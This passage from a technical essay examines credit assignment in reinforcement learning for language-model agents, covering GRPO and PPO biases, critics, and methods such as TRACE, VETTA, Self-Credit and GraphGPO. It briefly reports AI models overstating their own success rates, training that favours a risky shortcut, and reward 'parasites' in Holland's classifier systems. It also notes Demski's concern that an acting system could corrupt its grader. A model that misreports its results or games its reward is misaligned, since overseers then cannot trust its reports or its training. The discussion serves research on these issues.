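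Language models have been overconfident about their own success in tests, which is the opposite of what incoherence would suggest. An agent that expects a less capable policy to take over should be too pessimistic about difficult plans. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through a task. The models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their forecasts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an extreme case: after finishing its tasks, a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% when it was 22%.

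This overconfidence could come from self-delusion or from training on text by people who were better at the tasks than the model. The overconfidence doesn't rule out incoherence, because the forecast a model writes when asked may differ from the values implied by its choice of actions.

Training can improve a model's forecasts of its own results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small agent to state its confidence at each step and scored that confidence against the episode's outcome. Before training, the agent's confidence was hardly better than chance at separating steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. Afterwards, it was higher for a step from a successful episode than for one from a failed episode 68% to 85% of the time, depending on the environment. Most of the gain came from predicting at the first step which tasks the agent would fail.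 The agent was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which it would need to do to choose between two actions.

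## How credit for the result is divided among the steps

An agent repairing code may take 40 steps before the tests run, and training has to correct all 40 decisions using one number. That number doesn't identify which actions to repeat, a difficulty researchers call the *credit assignment problem*.

GRPO in its usual form gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so it makes all the steps of a failed attempt less likely and all the steps of a successful one more likely, whether or not each step helped. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined the individual steps of an agent early in its training on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. About 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

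### What one result contains

If the only reward comes at the end, the return $G$ is also the reward still to come at every step. Let $J$ be the agent's average return on the task. For an action $a$ at decision point $h$,

$$G - J = \underbrace{G - Q^\pi(h,a)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{Q^\pi(h,a) - V^\pi(h)}_{\text{the action's advantage}} + \underbrace{V^\pi(h) - J}_{\text{inherited situation}}.$$

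The equation holds for every step of every episode, because $Q$ and $V$ cancel. Only the middle term measures the decision.

Say the repair agent passes a certain task half the time, so $J = 0.5$. In one attempt it finds the fault early, which raises its expected pass rate to $V = 0.9$. It then rewrites a whole function where a one-line change would do. Attempts that continue from such a rewrite pass 60% of the time, so $Q = 0.6$. The later steps go well and the code passes, so $G = 1$. The signal for the rewrite is

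$$+0.5 = 0.4 - 0.3 + 0.4.$$

The rewrite lowered the expected pass rate by 30 percentage points, but training on this attempt makes the agent more likely to repeat the rewrite, because the steps before it were good and the steps after it turned out well.

"Later luck" here includes the agent's own later actions. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate those actions from chance in the environment. Without discounting, their equation is

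$$G = V^\pi(h_0) + \sum_t A^\pi(h_t,a_t) + \sum_t B_t, \qquad B_t = V^\pi(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big],$$

where the value after the last action is the return itself. They call the sum of advantages skill and the sum of the $B_t$ luck. Averaging both sides over the episodes of another policy gives the performance difference lemma.

The longer equation also shows how weak the signal for one step is. Its terms are uncorrelated, so on a given task their variances add to the variance of the return. In a 50-step attempt, a step's own advantage therefore accounts for at most 2% of the variance in the signal the step receives, on average.

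### Why coarse credit still points the right way

REINFORCE uses this whole signal to adjust the probability of the action taken. Over many episodes, the later luck averages to zero for each action, because $Q$ is the average return after that action. The inherited part is the same for every action at $h$, so it cancels, as $V$ does in the policy gradient theorem, leaving only the advantage.

Suppose the agent in the example rewrites the function a quarter of the time and otherwise makes the one-line change, which always passes. The average signal is $+0.1$ for the rewrite and $+0.5$ for the one-line change. Both are positive, but the two probabilities must sum to one and the one-line change has the larger signal, so the rewrite becomes rarer. Each visit to this point contributes $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$ on average to the gradient for the probability of rewriting, which equals the rewrite's pass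 rate minus that of the one-line change.

With the coarse signal, the contribution from a single visit has a variance of 1.17. If training could use the true advantages, $-0.3$ and $+0.1$, the average contribution would still be $-0.4$, but the variance would be 0.21. The coarse signal therefore needs 5.5 times as many visits for the same precision.

Subtracting a better baseline than $J$ helps only a little here. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) derives the baseline that minimises the variance at a given state. In this case that baseline is 0.7, which lowers the variance to 0.96. Subtracting $V = 0.9$ gives 1.17 again, because most of the noise comes from what happens later. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly reports that, in a simple control task with 100 steps, the choice of action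 contributed much less variance than the rest of the trajectory, so even a baseline that depended on the action would have removed little of the total.

### When the errors stop cancelling

Noise averages out only if each signal keeps its proper weight, and several common adjustments change those weights.

GRPO compares each attempt with a group average that includes that attempt. This shrinks every estimated advantage by the same fraction, a tenth for groups of ten, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the estimate stays proportional to the true advantage. Dividing the estimate by the group's standard deviation has larger effects. On a single task with pass-or-fail rewards, the division changes only the length of the average update, but across tasks it also changes the direction, because tasks whose rewards vary little get more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations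 on One Number* (2026) notes that for large groups, training with this division in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over tasks, where $p$ is the pass rate, instead of the average of $p$.

With large groups, a task with a pass rate of 50% gets a weight of 2 and a task with a pass rate of 99% gets a weight of about 10. A change to a shared parameter that gains two percentage points on the first task and loses one on the second would raise the average pass rate, but the normalised update moves the parameter in the opposite direction. Small groups reduce this distortion. With groups of ten, the weights are about 1.9 and 2.9, so the update moves the parameter in the direction that raises the average. The second weight is much smaller than before because nine in ten groups on the easier task contain no failure and so have no effect.

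Some developers discard groups in which all attempts pass or all fail. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), the advantages in the remaining groups are biased estimates, and normalising rescales the bias without removing it. For example, if a task has a pass rate of 10% and each group has ten attempts, an average of 15% of the attempts in the remaining groups pass, so the baseline is too high. But the discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient, and if the developer replaces them with attempts at freshly drawn tasks, the unnormalised update keeps its average direction. The bias matters more when someone uses a single advantage to measure how good an attempt was.

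When outcomes are random, normalising rewards can distort training even on a single decision. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* connects normalisation to overconfident forecasts. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a model loses reward in proportion to the squared error of its forecast. All forecasts in a group are close to 80% and are scored against the same outcome. Higher forecasts do slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. On average, these effects cancel out at 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the two effects equal in size. Because the event happens four times as often as not, training then pushes the forecasts above 80%.

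*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured a lasting effect of normalising in a special case where an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Normalising moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and a nine-billion-parameter model finished training within 0.01 of the predicted point. In ordinary training the effect can be hard to see. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Removing the division by the standard deviation and a similar division by answer length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for a standard run. That gap is about the size of the variation between runs, and all variants were still improving when training stopped.

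Clipping can also cause bias. For each action, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and $\hat A$ is its estimated advantage. The first update on a batch is unaffected, because $\rho$ starts at 1. If training reuses the batch until every action reaches its limit, only the sign of $\hat A$ still matters. Consider a careful procedure that returns 1 in 90% of attempts and 0 otherwise, and a shortcut that returns 1 in 99% and $-100$ in the rest, on a task where the average return is 0.5. The careful procedure averages 0.9 and the shortcut averages about zero. But the shortcut gets a positive signal more often, so training that responds only to signs favours it.

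### Critics, comparisons and restarts

A critic can reduce the variance in two ways. Used only as a baseline, it can be badly wrong without causing bias, because whatever it subtracts is the same for every action. It removes more noise if its estimate also replaces the later part of the episode. The signal is then the *temporal-difference error*,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t),$$

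the change in expected return from one step to the next. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) combines these errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses the reward from one step and the critic's estimate of all later rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus the baseline.

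Suppose a critic values the situation at 0.9 before the rewrite and 0.95 after it, although the true value after it is 0.6. With $\lambda = 0$ and no discounting, the rewrite scores $0.95 - 0.9 = +0.05$ every time, and more episodes don't correct the mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, it averages the correct score of $-0.3$, but each score includes the noise from all later steps. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ is a compromise, but it still depends heavily on the critic in long episodes, because a temporal-difference error 50 steps later has a weight of only 8%.

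Comparing actions taken in the same state removes the effect of earlier steps from an action's credit without a critic. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, groups steps from different attempts that began in the same state and compares the discounted returns that followed. Those returns still depend on luck after the action, and the method needs states that recur. A household game often returns to the same state, but two attempts at a software repair soon have different histories.

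Restarting the agent several times from the same state, as in the tests of single decisions, removes differences in the result that come from earlier steps. Averaging $n$ continuations of an action also divides the variance from later chance events by $n$. The resulting credit is unbiased for the current policy, but the extra runs take a lot of compute.

### Signals for single turns

Much recent work aims to estimate credit with less computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts 56 methods, 31 of them for agents or for a mixture of agents and reasoning. One method from 2026 gets its signal from a frozen model, another from a trained critic, and a third from the agent's own notes.

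Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train search agents on questions with known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far and assigns a probability to the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log probability per token of that answer after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

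A call that halves the remaining gap receives a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and a call that leaves the gap unchanged receives zero. The credits after $T$ calls add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $d_t$ is the gap after $t$ calls, so an agent can't increase its total by adding calls that don't narrow the gap.

A search that lists the right page may receive no credit until the agent opens the page. Tao and colleagues therefore average the credit over three successive calls, giving later calls less weight, although this averaging loses the exact protection against padding. They add the result to the usual GRPO advantage. As they increased the weight on turn credit, the smaller model's score rose from 33.6% to 35.6% and then fell to 31.1%. Spreading the credit over too many calls lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. These were single training runs, so small differences among them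 mean little.

In *VETTA*, the method of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, a critic estimates one value before each turn and another before each token. GAE turns both into advantages, which the method combines as

$$\hat A_{k,j} = \hat A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(\hat A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \text{average of } \hat A^{\text{token}} \text{ over turn } k\big),$$

for token $j$ of turn $k$. The turn's advantage sets the average credit, and the token term only redistributes credit within the turn. If the turn scores 0.1 and its three tokens score 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the combined values with $\alpha = 1$ are 0.4, 0 and $-0.1$.

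Subtracting the average raised the agent's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, from 55.0% to 72.8%. The critic keeps only the first two of the 28 layers in the language model it came from. Agents trained with this smaller critic did better than agents trained with a critic that kept all 28 layers, and the time spent on the critic fell by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop.

In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent judges its own steps. When its context fills up, it writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it considers important. The training program then looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same task, such as searches that found mostly the same documents. In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit unless a failed attempt also cites it, and the extra credit is larger if at least two successful attempts cite it. In a failed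 attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does.

These weights multiply the attempt's GRPO advantage and are never below 1. They can't change its sign, so the harmful rewrite in a passing attempt would still get a positive signal. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result, which is false whenever a step is good only because of what the agent does next. For example, running a test is good only if the agent reads the output.

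| Method | Model | Test | Success or accuracy | Best baseline with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 35.6% | 30.0% (GRPO) |
| TRACE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 42.6% | 39.7% (GSPO) |
| VETTA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 91.9% | 86.1% (GiGPO) |
| VETTA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 73.8% | 67.4% (GiGPO) |
| VETTA | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 95.5% | 94.3% (Turn-PPO) |
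| VETTA | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 76.0% | 75.2% (GiGPO) |
| VETTA | Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 52.2% | 50.7% (Turn-PPO) |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 40.6% | 32.1% (ECHO and SUPO) |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 47.0% | 41.4% (ECHO) |
| Self-Credit | Gemma4-E4B | GAIA | 39.2% | 34.3% (GRPO) |

BrowseComp-Plus contains difficult research questions about a fixed collection of documents, GAIA contains questions that require web research and other tools, and ScienceWorld contains scientific tasks in a text environment. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses the probability of a whole response. Like Self-Credit, ECHO and SUPO train agents that shorten their own histories.

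The scores of TRACE and Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus aren't comparable because TRACE trained on synthetic questions, while Self-Credit trained on 747 questions from the benchmark and kept 83 for testing. The larger model's 5.6-point lead amounts to about five of those 83 questions, although the scores are averages over three seeds. VETTA's gains are clearer for the smaller model than for the larger one. Its error estimates come from sampling a trained agent repeatedly rather than from repeating the training.

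A higher success rate doesn't show that each step received the right credit, since better exploration or a more stable optimiser could also raise it. Yin and colleagues tested their credit more directly by checking whether the cited turns were those that found the key documents. For the larger model's searches, the F1 score for this agreement was 59.7%, compared with 43.1% for citing every turn. Choosing turns at random instead of by citation lowered that model's accuracy from 47.0% to 38.6%. The citations therefore carry useful information, but a turn that finds a key document doesn't necessarily have a positive advantage. A restart test on a sample of turns would measure the advantage directly.

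### Whether credit requires a model

All three methods use something besides the return: a reference model, a critic or a rule for matching turns. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that there is a reason for this. Demski defines credit assignment as using feedback to improve a strategy, and compares learning to predict with learning to act. A predictor sees what happened, so it knows in which direction to correct its prediction. An agent sees the result of the action it took but not what another action would have earned, and it may not know which of its past actions produced the reward.

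Demski concludes that an agent must either assume some connection between rewards and actions or learn a model and derive the credit from it. One such assumption is that experience divides into episodes, with the rewards in each episode depending only on the actions in that episode. Another is ergodicity, which here means that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, so errors can average out. A critic counts as a model in this sense even though it predicts only expected reward.

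On this view, learning to act takes two systems, one that learns to predict and one that learns from the predictions. Demski finds this unsatisfying and possibly unstable, because the acting system must not be able to corrupt the system that grades it. An early example is John Holland's classifier systems of the 1970s, in which small rules passed reward back to the rules that had activated them. Some rules became parasites that collected reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything.

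One commenter objected that REINFORCE works without a critic, though it needs more data. Demski replied that REINFORCE relies on episodes. The commenter then proposed a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Demski first called that weighting a fixed and rather poor model of which actions cause which rewards, but later accepted that wrongly assigned rewards and punishments should cancel over time. The weighting could instead express how much the agent cares about distant rewards. Demski granted that the version without episodes was a "plausible counterexample" but suspected that it might still need ergodicity.

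Another commenter suggested Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff by each member's contribution. Demski answered that computing them requires knowing what would have happened without a given member, which takes a model or a rerun. Demski raises evolution as an exception, because it improves organisms without a model. But evolution compares the reproductive success of many genomes in each generation, whereas an agent normally sees the result of only one action at a time.

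The reply about REINFORCE is strong for the agents that developers train today, because their tasks have a start and an end, and developers can repeat a task as often as the budget allows. A GRPO group resembles a generation in evolution, since it compares several attempts at one task. These agents can therefore get unbiased credit without a learned model, and adding one mainly saves data at the risk of bias. Demski's argument applies with more force to an agent that learns while working for months in a world nobody can reset. The argument also points to an assumption that having episodes doesn't guarantee, which is that the reward depends on the action and not also on the policy. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption, so REINFORCE assigns the wrong credit there however many episodes it uses.

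*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to a search agent's turns without using known answers. It groups the agent's final answers by meaning and gives more weight to groups that are common and supported by the retrieved documents. A turn earns credit if it makes the final answer of its own attempt more predictable. On seven benchmarks, this method beat others that lacked known answers and approached the average score of a baseline that had them. It works only to the extent that common, well-supported answers are correct, because an agent that is consistently misled gets credit for the turns that misled it.

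### Whose later decisions the credit assumes

Even credit with no noise or bias depends on which policy makes the later decisions. The policy gradient requires $A^\pi$, the advantage under the current policy. Under the policy "A, then always A", starting with B has a negative advantage, although the best policy starts with B. An agent with perfect credit under its current policy would therefore learn to avoid B faster than an agent with noisy credit. In the mountain race, a random runner would learn to avoid the ridge for the same reason.

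GraphGPO, a method from Cheng and colleagues, makes credit depend less on the current policy's mistakes. It merges all attempts at a task into one graph of states and finds the shortest known route from each state to success. An action gets credit for reaching a state with a shorter route, even if the attempt later failed. If a group of random runners includes a success on each path, the ridge and the forest are equally far from success and get equal credit. The blame for falling into the chasm goes to the branch that led there, so a runner's mistake at the fork no longer counts against choosing the ridge.

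This form of credit is optimistic in another way, because the graph leaves out the forest's one-in-four chance of failure. The guarantee that better actions get more credit holds only in deterministic environments. The method can also use only the routes that some attempt has found. If the ridge had ten forks and each group had eight attempts, only about one group in 250 would contain a random runner who got through. Cheng and colleagues also keep the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, so that the signal isn't lost at states that occur only once.

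Credit under the best policy has a drawback while the agent is still learning. It would send a random runner to the ten-fork ridge immediately, where the runner would almost always fail. Those failures could be worthwhile, but only if they taught the runner which branches to take before training ended. TRACE depends on yet another policy, because its frozen model estimates how well the starting model could answer from the transcript, whether or not the current agent would use the evidence. A developer may reasonably choose any of these signals to speed up training, but a test of sequential optimality has to use $A^\pi$, since the property concerns the decisions this agent will make later.
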